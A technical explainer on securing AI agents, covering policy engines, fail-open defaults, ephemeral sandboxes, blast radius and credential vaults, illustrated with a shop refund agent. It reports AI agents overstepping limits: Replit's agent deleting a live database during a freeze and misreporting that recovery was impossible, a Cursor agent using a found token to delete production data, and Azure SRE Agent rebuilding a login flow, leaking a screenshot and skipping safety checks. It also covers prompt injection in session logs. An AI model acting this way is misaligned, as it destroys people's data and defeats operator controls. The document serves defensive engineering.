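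### Microsoft's toolkit and the time a check takes

Microsoft released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit attaches to agent frameworks' existing extension points, so developers can add it with a few lines of configuration. It uses fixed rules to decide whether each action may proceed. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), which records that design choice, argues that a model in this role would give variable answers and depend on a service that might be unavailable. It also notes that model-based guards add tens to hundreds of milliseconds of latency.

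Fixed rules are much faster. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark*, a governed action took a median of 0.009 milliseconds with policy checks alone, and 99% took no more than 0.032. Adding trust checks and a tamper-evident audit log raised the median to 0.07 milliseconds and the 99th percentile to 0.42, mostly because of the log. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* puts the full overhead for one agent in one process at under 0.1 milliseconds, but the slowest actions in the benchmark exceeded that with the log on. For messages between separate agents, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds.

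The shop's proxy runs on another machine, a setup the benchmark doesn't measure. Microsoft puts a network round trip at 1 to 10 milliseconds and a typical model call at 200 to 2,000. The kettle conversation involves four model calls and three tool calls, so the proxy round trips would add at most 30 milliseconds to at least 800 milliseconds of model calls, or less than 4%. Database reads and durable writes would add more, but delay is still a weak reason to keep this check inside the agent's process.

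Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit, warns that a compromised agent running in the same process as the engine could tamper with the information the engine uses to make its decision. For high-security uses, it recommends running the engine in a separate process or signing that information. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's open-source blog, describes running the engine as a sidecar.

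A separate engine is useless if nothing enforces its decisions. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* leaves decisions to the toolkit's newer policy layer and requires the program that hosts the agent to carry them out. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* adds that the host must refuse if a decision needs human approval and no approver is available.

The toolkit blocks an action if an error occurs while evaluating it, and no setting changes this. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) justifies this by the risk that attackers will trigger errors on purpose. A mistake in a policy can therefore block legitimate actions, but Microsoft argues that people notice and fix this quickly, whereas nobody may notice an error that lets actions through. The argument is sound for refunds, but the shop would need a way to send the kettle fire warning that does not depend on the toolkit.

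### How a fail-closed design fails open

The toolkit's rule about errors does not cover its defaults. Under the draft specification, the engine allows an action that no rule matches unless the operator changes the default, and it allows everything if no policy has loaded. Microsoft warns that a developer could forget to load the policy files and still see the status "governed" on the dashboard. In another part of the toolkit, an empty list of permitted tools permits all tools, so an operator who deletes the last entry to lock an agent down would instead remove the restriction.

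Missing data can also let an action through. Suppose the shop writes a rule that denies refunds with an "amount" above 200, and a request arrives with the sum under "total". Under the specification, a condition on a missing field is false, so the rule does not apply and the default allows the refund. If the rule instead allowed refunds with an "amount" of 200 or less, and the default were to deny, the engine would refuse the same request. Wiggers's gateway has a similar weakness. If an agent's verified token lacks the expected identifier, the gateway names the agent "unknown", which would match no ordinary entry on the list of stopped agents.

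A program swallows an exception when it catches an error and carries on as if nothing had happened, as Gemini CLI's policy check did. Microsoft's draft could also let an action proceed after a failed check. One passage requires the engine to deny an action if it cannot communicate with an outside policy service, but another requires it to skip any service that returns an error and, if every service does so, to apply the default, which may be "allow". A developer could reasonably follow either passage, but setting the default to "deny" makes both lead to refusal. CapFence reports some failures as exceptions that the calling program must treat as refusals, so a careless error handler could let an action proceed when it should be refused.

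Cached permissions can be out of date, a problem engineers call stale authorization. For example, a proxy might cache permission for refunds at 9:00 and reuse it at 9:05, after an operator has pressed the stop switch. The proxy can safely cache a numbered version of an action's definition, since that version never changes. But it should read the stop switch and the running total afresh for every refund, and refuse the refund if it cannot, because using the last known value would be failing open.

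Even a sound check fails if it comes too late. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder when they open it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could include commands to run automatically. A developer who opened someone else's project to review it could therefore run an attacker's commands. Anthropic fixed all three vulnerabilities by having Claude Code wait until the user had accepted the prompt before reading or executing project settings. The company advises other developers to treat such settings like a request from the internet.

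The same danger arises wherever an agent can influence the configuration of its own check. Microsoft's draft lets each folder have its own policy file, which can exclude the policies of the folders above it. A separate rule stops a lower policy from overriding a higher policy's denials, but that rule has no effect once the higher policy is excluded. Operators should therefore keep policy files where the agent cannot write to them.

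### Testing by disabling each dependency

The failure table can serve as a test plan. In a test copy of the system, the shop replaces the payment service with a dummy that records every call. It then makes one dependency fail at a time: the credential issuer, the action definitions, the policy engine, the budget store, the log and the stop switch. For each, the shop should test three failures, making eighteen tests in total: the dependency is unreachable, it answers too slowly, or it returns an empty or meaningless reply.

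During each fault, a script sends an otherwise valid €60 refund. The test passes only if the dummy receives nothing and someone receives an alert. When the fault is in the credential issuer, the script has to wait until the agent's current credential expires before sending the refund. The shop then repairs the fault and sends the refund again. This time it must go through, because otherwise a proxy that refused everything would pass all eighteen tests. Lookups and safety notices need separate runs because the table allows them to proceed during some failures.

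The script should send requests directly to the proxy, because a model that declines forbidden requests can hide a missing control. When Wiggers asked his agent to open a salary file it had no permission to read, the model declined. That didn't show that the permission system worked, so he tried to read the file directly, and the storage service refused the request. Microsoft's toolkit includes nine templates for simulating faults, which mosiddi says cover problems such as network delays, tool timeouts and simultaneous access.

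The shop should repeat the tests after every change to code or configuration. Oswal and Cadeddu found a readiness check in their own system that could never report a failure, and only a deliberate fault would expose that kind of defect. In another test, the shop switches off the proxy while a program in the agent's sandbox tries to reach the payment service directly. If the program can make a refund, a compromised agent can too, regardless of the proxy's rules.

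## How one ephemeral invocation runs

The proxy limits what the refund agent can do with the shop's money. The shop can also limit how long a break-in lasts by running the agent in ephemeral environments, because anything an attacker leaves on disk or in memory disappears when the environment is destroyed.

The morning after the kettle refund, the customer writes again to ask whether the €60 has gone through and when a toaster from another order will arrive. The shop runs one invocation for each customer message, so the environment that handled the refund no longer exists.

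### From message to clean-up

The message reaches a small service that is always running. This service identifies the customer, finds the session and adds the message to the session log before anything else starts, so the message survives even if every later stage fails. It has to match customers to sessions correctly, because a mistake would put one customer in another's conversation and the platform may not check the match. For AgentCore, the hosted agent runtime from Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* leaves the matching to the calling software.

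The platform then creates an execution environment from an image, a fixed package of operating-system files, libraries and the shop's own code. Every invocation starts from the same image, and changes to files are stored separately. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for agent-written code that keeps these changes in a temporary in-memory layer on top of a read-only file system, so the image stays unaltered and the changes vanish with the environment. If the shop records the image's hash at build time, the platform can refuse to start a copy that doesn't match.

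Creating the environment can be slow. When Sivaraman and colleagues started a container whose image was not yet on the machine, it took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack three large data-science libraries. A snapshot, a saved copy of a running program's memory, avoids most of this work because the platform resumes the program instead of starting it again. With the files already on the machine, loading one of the three libraries took 1.00 to 2.80 seconds, even with its code compiled in advance. Restoring a snapshot that already contained the library took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

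However, every copy of a snapshot starts with the same memory, including any secrets in it. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* cautions that programs that generate unique content at startup may need extra code to work with snapshots. Suppose two copies of the refund agent generated the same idempotency key, which a payment service uses to detect repeated requests. The service could treat the second customer's refund as a repeat of the first and never pay it. The shop should take its snapshot before the program loads any credentials or customer data, and generate such keys only after restoring it.

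Next, the harness reads the session log. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, the harness can fetch part of the log and shorten it before sending it to the model. The shortened version is lost when the harness shuts down unless the harness saves it, but the original entries stay in the log. If the log does not respond, the invocation must stop. A harness that continued with an empty history would have no record of yesterday's refund, so the model might request it again, and the €60 request would be within both of the proxy's limits.

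The harness now calls the model and writes each reply to the log before acting on it. If the environment crashes during a call, the shop loses only the unfinished reply.

The log already contains the payment service's confirmation, so the model can answer the question about the €60 without a tool. The toaster requires an order lookup, and the harness requests a sandbox only at this point. If the sandbox fails to start, the harness should return an error to the model. If the harness ran the lookup program in its own environment instead, it would be failing open, because the sandbox's limits on files and network addresses would not apply there. The lookup result goes into the log, and the platform destroys the sandbox along with any files the program made. A file worth keeping, such as a receipt, has to go to outside storage first.

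The harness writes the final reply to the log before sending it to the customer. If the write fails, the harness should hold the reply back, because the next invocation would otherwise have no record of what the shop told the customer.

Finally, the platform destroys the environment, including its memory, temporary files, running programs and open connections. This removes any program an attacker planted there, but it also removes evidence, so investigators have to rely on what the harness and proxy logged.

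An attack can persist across invocations through the session log. If a customer's message contains an injected instruction, every later invocation in that session may read it from the log and feed it to the model again, even if its environment is clean. Anthropic expects this kind of persistence to become a larger problem as agents carry more memory and files from one session to the next.

### Moving the harness out of the sandbox

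The lifecycle above keeps the harness and the sandbox separate. The first version of Managed Agents put both in one container with the session. This was simpler because Claude could edit files directly and Anthropic's engineers did not have to design interfaces between separate services.

In April 2026, Anthropic described what went wrong. If a container failed, its session was lost, and if one stopped responding, an engineer had to restore it manually. The engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a harness bug, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same. To tell them apart, someone had to open a command line inside the container, but it often held a customer's data, so in practice the engineers could not debug it. The harness also assumed that everything the agent worked on was in the same container, so customers who wanted an agent to work inside their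 private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

In the new design, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text. If the container fails, the harness passes the error to the model. If the model retries, a standard recipe produces a new container. If the harness fails, a new one can resume from the session log. The sandbox can run on Anthropic's machines or the customer's, because the harness needs only the text that comes back. Separating the harness from the sandbox also puts the credentials out of the sandbox's reach.

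The agent also began to respond sooner. In the old design, every session had to wait for its container to start, copy the code repository and fetch pending events before the model could begin, even if the session never ran any code. After the change, the median time to first token, which is the wait before the model's reply begins, fell by about 60%. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. The larger drop suggests that container start-up had caused most of the longest waits.

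These percentages describe only the start of the reply. A session that runs code still needs a container. According to Anthropic's account in June, the service prepares the container while the model is reasoning, so the user notices a delay only if the container takes longer than the model.

Anthropic's engineers moved Claude Cowork's agent loop out of its virtual machine to improve reliability, because the whole product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. While inside, the loop could see only the folders the user had shared and Claude's settings folder. The engineers also moved out the local connectors, small programs that link the agent to other software. These had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the virtual machine could break them.

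Anthropic's judgement that the move reduced security only slightly depends on the loop working properly. If the loop had a bug like Codewhale's, parts of a model's reply could now run as code directly on the user's computer, whereas the original design would have contained them.

But the original design also had a security drawback, because the software that companies use to spot attacks on employees' computers could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

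### What the sandbox shares with its host

A sandbox's strength depends largely on what it shares with the machine it runs on. The most important shared component is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs request its services through system calls.

Containers on the same machine share its kernel. Linux hides each container's files and processes from the others and can restrict the system calls each one makes. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on starting virtual machines faster, points out that one kernel vulnerability can compromise every customer on the server. Blocking more system calls reduces the danger but breaks programs that need them. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) cites research showing that a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224 different system calls.

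gVisor places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the untrusted code and the host. As the gVisor project explains, this program handles the code's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own to the host's kernel. An attacker therefore has fewer ways to reach a bug in the real one. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its claude.ai chat service, and Google uses it for Cloud Run Functions, according to *Towards Energy-Efficient Serverless Computing with Hardware Isolation* (2025).

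A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Amazon built Firecracker to run microVMs for AWS Lambda, its service for serverless functions. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to break through Firecracker to reach the host. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, so an attacker has less code to search for flaws. It also runs inside a sandbox that allows it only 24 system calls. MicroVMs still share the physical processor, and some attacks infer another program's data from the processor's behaviour. Amazon turns off certain processor features to make this harder.

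An isolate is a separate instance of a language engine, and one process can run many of them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs customers' code in isolates of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. Varda, Pai and Gupta acknowledge in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical software for running virtual machines. Cloudflare therefore adds a second sandbox around the isolates and installs V8 security fixes within hours.

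| Environment | Shared with the host | Reported start-up time | Reported memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | Hundreds of milliseconds | Hundreds of megabytes |
| gVisor container | A limited part of the kernel | 290 to 420 milliseconds from a snapshot | Not reported |
| Firecracker microVM | Hardware and a small part of the kernel | Under 125 milliseconds | Under 5 megabytes of overhead |
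| V8 isolate | The process and the kernel | A few milliseconds | A few megabytes |

The figures measure different things, so they do not show that microVMs start faster than containers. Amazon's 125 milliseconds is the time to boot a minimal system until the application's code begins, and its 5 megabytes excludes the application. The gVisor times, from Sivaraman and colleagues, include a loaded data-science library. The figures for containers and isolates come from Cloudflare, which sells both but was promoting isolates.

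Even 125 milliseconds to create a microVM was too slow for Lambda when a user was waiting, so Amazon keeps a few booted in advance. The average number needed is the arrival rate of requests for new microVMs multiplied by the time it takes to create one. If twenty complaints reached the shop over one second, Amazon would need 20 × 0.125, or 2.5, spare microVMs on average, and more if the complaints all arrived at once.

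Agents that write their own code are harder to prepare for, because nobody knows in advance which libraries they will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 recorded sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent loaded new packages after its first turn. A snapshot with every package would be slow to restore. In their tests, restoring took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 100-megabyte snapshot would take about 0.63 seconds and a 1,000-megabyte one about 3.4 seconds. Readie instead stores 33 smaller snapshots and picks the one with the lowest expected total time to restore it and load any missing packages. It prepared environments for test scripts in an average of 0.77 seconds, compared with about 4.9 seconds for one large shared image. On scripts from a different source, its average rose to 1.86 seconds.

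The refund agent needs only one small snapshot because its tools never change. It runs only programs the shop wrote, so a tightly restricted container may be enough. An agent that runs code written by a model needs the stronger isolation of gVisor or a microVM, since anyone who can inject a prompt may be able to choose that code.

### When an old environment serves a new request

Function platforms often reuse environments. When a Lambda function finishes, the platform freezes its environment and may thaw it for the next request, which is called a warm start. AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle* reports that cold starts, which create a new environment, make up under 1% of invocations and take from under 100 milliseconds to over a second. Most invocations therefore run in an environment that earlier invocations have used.

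Variables kept outside the program's main function and files in the /tmp directory survive into the next invocation, and unfinished background processes resume. If the function crashes, Lambda restarts the program but does not clear /tmp. Agache and colleagues illustrate reuse with a short function that adds one to a number and returns it. The number rises with each invocation in the same environment but starts at zero in a new one. In 2020, a Lambda environment could last up to 12 hours, and AWS now says it replaces environments every few hours.

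Lambda never shares an environment between AWS customers, according to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*. But the shop is a single AWS customer, and the same function handles everyone who writes to it. Suppose the lookup program saves the toaster order in a file in /tmp, and the next invocation in the same environment serves someone else. If the second lookup fails and the program reads the old file, the second person could receive the first person's address.

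An attacker can do this deliberately. *Serverless Computing* (2021), a paper on the security of function platforms, warns that someone who compromises a function can use /tmp to continue an attack across invocations. Malicious files there are hard to distinguish from the application's own. A planted background process would be worse, because it could resume while the agent handles another customer's message.

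In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced a setting that stops Lambda from reusing an environment for different tenants (the separate users or organisations that a function serves). The caller supplies a tenant identifier with each request. In AWS's demonstration, a request counter reached 2 on tenant A's second call and started at 1 for tenant B. According to AWS's *Tenant isolation*, a request without an identifier fails, which is the right default for a fail-closed runtime.

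Lambda may still reuse an environment for the same tenant. If the shop used each session's identifier as the tenant, files could pass only between messages in the same conversation. A new identifier for every message would prevent reuse, but AWS charges for each new environment and limits how many can exist, including idle ones. The setting also rules out Lambda's snapshots and pre-started environments, so cold starts become more common. All tenants share the function's permissions, so a compromised invocation can still do whatever the function is allowed to do.

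Another solution is to reuse the environment but reset it between requests. *Groundhog* (Alzayat, Mace and colleagues, 2022) first runs a function on dummy input to load its libraries, then saves a copy of the process's memory before any real data arrives. During each request, Linux marks the blocks of memory that the function changes. After the function returns, Groundhog copies the original contents back into those blocks and restores the rest of the process to its saved state. It holds the next request until the reset is complete, so a reset that hangs delays a customer without exposing data.

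A typical request changed 3.3% of the function's memory, and the median reset took 3.7 milliseconds. Across 58 test functions, Groundhog increased request time by a median of 1.5% over ordinary reuse, and by 54% in the worst case. Most of the reset happens after the function has returned its result, so it matters more on a busy server. The server could handle a median of 2.5% fewer requests, and about half as many for the worst-affected functions.

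Groundhog resets one process and cannot undo changes to outside storage. It also doesn't let functions open arbitrary network connections. Because it relies on the kernel being sound, an attacker who had taken over the kernel could survive the reset, whereas a new microVM would come with a new kernel. Research on resets has since extended to agents. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a way to save and roll back stateful agents' sandboxes within milliseconds.

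Alzayat and colleagues decided against starting a new container for every request because it would add hundreds of milliseconds to functions that often finish in less than a second. The delay matters less for an agent, which spends most of its time waiting for the model. Microsoft estimates that the four model calls in the kettle conversation take 0.8 to 8 seconds. A new microVM that starts in 125 milliseconds would add about 2% to 16% to that time.

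### How often to destroy the environment

A runtime can discard an environment after each tool call, request or session. The longer it waits, the longer an attacker's files and programs can last.

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating faults in cloud systems, starts a new process for each tool call. It ends that process, and any others the process started, as soon as the call finishes, so one call cannot read another's environment variables, where programs often keep credentials. But the processes run inside a microVM that outlasts them, so files they leave on the disk remain after they end. Readie destroys the whole container after each script. Because an agent analysing a large dataset would then have to reload it for every script, Readie also offers sessions in which scripts share an environment and its variables, but these sessions do not protect scripts from one another.

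*AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service for working with proofs in the programming language Lean. The service runs each request in its own process, which cannot use the network or write files, and nothing the process changes carries over to a later request. If it crashes or gets stuck in a loop, other requests are unaffected. This works well because each request is self-contained. A conversation can work the same way only if its history is stored outside the process, as the shop's history is stored in the session log.

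AgentCore keeps one microVM for a whole session, so files and memory remain available between messages. By default, it destroys the microVM after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, so a program planted early in a busy session could run for almost eight hours. If the customer writes again later, the session continues in a new microVM, with only the files the operator stored outside the old one.

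Some services save an idle environment instead of destroying it. AWS's Lambda MicroVMs, introduced in June 2026, can suspend a microVM and later resume it with its memory, disk and running programs intact. Managed Agents also saves idle containers. This is convenient for a user who returns after a break, but any program an attacker had planted in the microVM would resume too.

Disposing of the refund agent's sandbox after each message is enough. The sandbox holds nothing the next message needs, so keeping it longer would save only start-up time. Disposing of it after every tool call would gain little, because the lookups within one message all serve the same customer. If that customer asked about five orders, starting five microVMs would take half a second longer than starting one, and any injected text would still be in the conversation.

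A coding agent has more reason to keep its environment for a session, since it may spend an afternoon installing packages and building software there. If the environment is kept, the operator should assume that a malicious file the agent opens early on can affect everything it does until the session ends.

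## What an agent can still reach and damage

Destroying an agent's environment undoes only the changes inside it. Suppose a hostile message gets the refund agent to pay a fraudster €200, and the platform destroys the agent's environment a second later. The next customer gets a clean environment, but the payment still goes through. Any email the agent sent stays in the recipient's inbox, and a stranger who has read a customer's address still knows it.

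The shop may be able to cancel the refund before the bank settles it, or claim the money back. It can follow a wrong email with a correction, but it can do nothing about the address.

An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or disclose with the access it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as what one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs a new authorization. Under both definitions, it depends on the agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, and on any other service that will act on its behalf. The list of tools in the agent's instructions can understate it. The refund agent's instructions mention only lookups, refunds and email, but if someone had left a database password in the sandbox, the agent could reach the whole database.

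### Authority, network reach, rate and time

Authority is what the agent's credentials and tools permit, such as refunds of up to €200. Network reach is the set of outside services to which the agent can send data. Rate is how fast it can act, and time is how long its access lasts. For refunds, the largest possible loss is the amount of each refund multiplied by the rate and the time, unless a limit on the total stops the payments first:

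largest loss = the smaller of (amount × rate × time) and the total limit

In the shop example, which uses invented figures, an attacker controls an agent that can make two €200 refunds a minute. The agent proves its identity to the proxy with a credential that expires. The table compares the loss if the proxy enforces only the €200 limit on each refund with the loss if it also enforces the team's limit of €1,000 a day.

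| How long the credential works | Two refunds a minute | One refund a second | Either rate, with the team limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | €4,000 | €120,000 | €1,000 |
| One hour | €24,000 | €720,000 | €1,000 |
| One day | €576,000 | €17,280,000 | €1,000 |

A ten-minute credential cuts the possible loss in a day by a factor of 144 compared with a standing credential, which never expires. The team limit cuts it much further. At two refunds a minute, the agent reaches that limit in two and a half minutes, so a credential would have to expire sooner than that to reduce the loss further. At one refund a second, it would have to expire within five seconds. Because software acts so quickly, a short credential lifetime helps less than restricted authority and shared limits do.

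The true cost is slightly above €1,000, because once the fraudster has used up the limit, the proxy refuses genuine customers for the rest of the day. With 15 genuine requests a day at €5 each, that adds up to €75. The limit resets at midnight, so an attack that spans midnight could take €2,000.

The factor of 144 holds only if the attacker cannot get a second credential. An attacker who steals the credential and uses it elsewhere loses access when it expires, but one who controls the conversation can send another message, and the platform will start a new environment with a new credential.

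*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) limits a credential to a number of operations, n, instead of a period of time. After n operations the agent must ask the issuing authority for a new credential, and the authority refuses if an operator has withdrawn access. The agent can therefore perform at most n more operations after the withdrawal, however fast it works. If n is 1, the shop loses at most one more €200 refund, but the agent has to contact the authority before every refund.

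Withdrawing a time-limited credential is less exact. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the change takes time to spread, that services may have cached the credential, and that requests already under way still complete. If the change takes up to ten minutes to spread, as it can on Microsoft's cloud, withdrawing a ten-minute credential may achieve no more than letting it expire. The paper also distinguishes exposure from harm, because an agent can do something irreversible within seconds. It recommends that such actions either stay outside the agent's authority or need approval each time.

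*Bounded Agents* (2026) formally defines an agent's blast radius in terms of both its authority and a budget. It gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for the damage it could contribute, and gives each agent a ceiling. The blast radius contains every resource that is within the agent's permissions and whose score is no higher than the unused part of the ceiling. In the shop's terms, €240 of the daily limit remained after the kettle refund, so the blast radius still included a €200 refund. After a refund of that size, it would include only refunds of up to €40.

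The paper proves that a sub-agent's blast radius can't exceed its parent agent's, provided its permissions and remaining budget are no larger than the parent's. This limit applies to each sub-agent separately, so five sub-agents with €240 each could still pay out €1,200 in total unless they draw on one shared budget.

A limit restricts only the actions it counts, so the €1,000 refund total does not restrict lookups. If the lookup program could open any customer's order, an agent making ten lookups a second could read 6,000 orders in ten minutes without issuing a refund. Restricting lookups to the current customer's orders reduces that to a handful, however fast the agent works.

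### Limiting exposure time before agents

Engineers replaced servers on a schedule, whether or not anyone had noticed an attack, well before they built agents. In self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT), several virtual servers share the work. A controller takes each one offline in turn, destroys it and reloads it from a clean image while another takes its place. Huang, Arsenault and Sood (2006), citing SCIT as their own earlier work, designed an algorithm to keep the service available during the rotation. Bangalore and Sood (2009), in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, described a shift from detecting and preventing break-ins to containing the losses from them. They reported cutting a server's exposure time, the period it spends online between cleanings, from several months to less than a minute.

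The case for SCIT rested on how long intruders stayed. Nagarajan and Sood (2014), in *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, cited an industry report that found an average of more than 34 days between break-in and discovery. In 34 days, an attacker with a standing credential could take €34,000 from the shop even with the daily limit in force. With a stolen ten-minute credential, the attacker could take €1,000, or €2,000 if the ten minutes spanned midnight. The two controls work well together because the limit caps each day's loss and the credential's short life caps the number of days.

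Nagarajan and Sood also counted the running processes, open ports and other components of a web server that an attacker might exploit. They found 1,537 on a fresh server, 1,565 after four hours of use and 1,699 after 32 days. Four hours is less than 1% of 32 days but produced about a sixth of the growth, so cleaning the server more often brought a less than proportional benefit. The count measures risk only roughly, because it treats every component as equally risky and comes from a single test machine.

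Cleaning servers more often requires more spare servers, because preparing a clean one takes a fixed time, according to *Economics of Resilient Cloud Services* (2016). The application must also keep its state outside those servers, as the refund agent does with its session log.

SCIT works best against attacks that take time. In one of Nagarajan and Sood's examples, replacing a server took 44 seconds and delayed the attacker by another 166 seconds, because the attacker had to find the new server and start guessing passwords again. An attacker who has found a message that fools the refund agent has no such work to repeat. Every new environment contains the same model and instructions, so the message may well succeed again, and the refund goes through in seconds.

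### Mistaken agents with too much authority

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent changes to live systems. The agent also told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

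Nobody had attacked the agent. The freeze failed because it was an instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. A shorter-lived environment would not have helped, since one command was enough. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which reduces the agent's authority. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

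In April 2026, an agent made a similar deletion using a credential it had found for itself. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of the database's host, Railway, gives the company's account. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

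Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same call deleted the volume's backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab said that the call had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster-recovery copies at another site. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that no credential an agent can reach should be able to delete backups or shorten their retention period.

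Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, but its API deleted immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to the API, so a deletion can be reversed for two days even if the agent doesn't recognise its mistake. The shop could similarly hold each refund for an hour before paying it, which would inconvenience customers little but would help only if someone checked the queue during that hour.

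Removing an agent's permission to delete is often not enough to protect data, because writing can destroy data too. Claude Cowork can open a user's folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. The agent could still replace a document's contents with nonsense, so the user needs earlier versions to restore.

In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe several milder failures from the development of Azure SRE Agent, the company's cloud-troubleshooting agent. During an early test, the agent's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens. Another time, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the image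 to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The screenshot was a test image, but customer data could have left the same way.

The agent also found a credential in a customer's code. It quoted the credential in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. In the last case, the agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. It had completed three when the log service it relied on went down. It should have stopped there, but it went ahead after recalling a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe.

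That shutdown is a clear example of failing open. The safety checks were steps for the agent to follow, and the approval policy did not cover the path it used, so nothing outside the agent blocked the shutdown when a check could not finish. The other incidents were reasonable attempts to complete a task in an environment that allowed an unsafe method. Microsoft had put the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote on the same machine. Its engineers then moved the code and tools into a microVM and kept the harness, policy and credentials outside it.

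### Using a credential without holding it

Most passwords and access tokens work for anyone who has a copy. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent holding one can therefore reveal it as well as use it. The paper proposes giving the agent permission for a specific action instead, such as one kind of web request, while a trusted program keeps the credential and makes the request. An attacker can't steal that permission and use it from another computer.

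Another option is to leave the credential in the sandbox and restrict what it allows. Anthropic considered this for Managed Agents but objected that it assumes limits on what Claude can do with a restricted token, and those limits may not hold as models improve. Keeping the token out of the sandbox avoids that assumption, but restrictions are still needed because the agent can ask the proxy to use the token.

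Azure SRE Agent uses standard programs that are designed to receive a credential, such as git, which manages versions of code. Microsoft's engineers did not want to rewrite them all, so they gave the programs a handle instead, a string that is useless by itself. Git includes the handle in its request, which has to pass through a proxy outside the microVM.

The proxy checks that the tool call is still active, that the request is for the authorised repository and the approved operation, and that the handle has not been used before. It then replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request. If the real credential expires, it is also renewed outside the microVM, so the agent has no login to reconstruct.

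Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear how fully the product follows this design. One passage describes a separate service that issues a short-lived token to each tool's process in the sandbox, while another states that tool code never handles tokens. According to the documentation, the agent's general identity tokens last about an hour, and the tokens issued for each tool call can be used only once. At the refund agent's rate of two refunds a minute and without a team limit, a general identity token would allow €24,000 in refunds and a single-use token €200.

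Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a credential vault made by their own company, Corvic. They ran code in its sandbox and looked for the credential in the program's settings, in common file locations and in the requests it prepared. They also sent requests to three outside services that echo what they receive, to see whether the vault would attach the credential to a request for the wrong destination. All 16 checks had the expected result. The credential did not appear anywhere they looked, and a genuine request to GitHub succeeded. The GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the other checks.

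In a separate request to an economic-data service, the vault put the key in the wrong part of the message, and the service rejected the request. The tool did not work but the key stayed secret, so the error was fail-closed. Sixteen checks are too few to show how well the vault would withstand a determined attacker, and the researchers did not test redirected requests or a compromised destination.

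They then scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, using their own judgement rather than measurements. The score for finding a credential in the sandbox fell from 20 to 4, the score for prompt injection from 25 to 12, and the score for a credential with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The last drop is predictably small, since a vault attaches a key regardless of what the key permits. If the refund agent's vault held a key that could pay any amount and the proxy did not check the amount, an attacker could have any amount paid without seeing the key.

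*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an architecture for healthcare agents in which someone who takes over an agent cannot obtain the keys but can still use the proxy. The proxy therefore limits how many requests the agent makes, where they go and how much data each one carries. The size limit would slow the theft of a large database, but a home address or a password fits easily into a small request.

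A vault protects only the secrets that someone has put there. Azure SRE Agent found the credential in a customer's code, as ordinary text in the result of a permitted action. The note in memory not to use it came too late, because copies were already in the agent's memory and its report. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them. The filter can remove only what it recognises, so a password that looks like an ordinary word may get through.

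### Where the agent can send data

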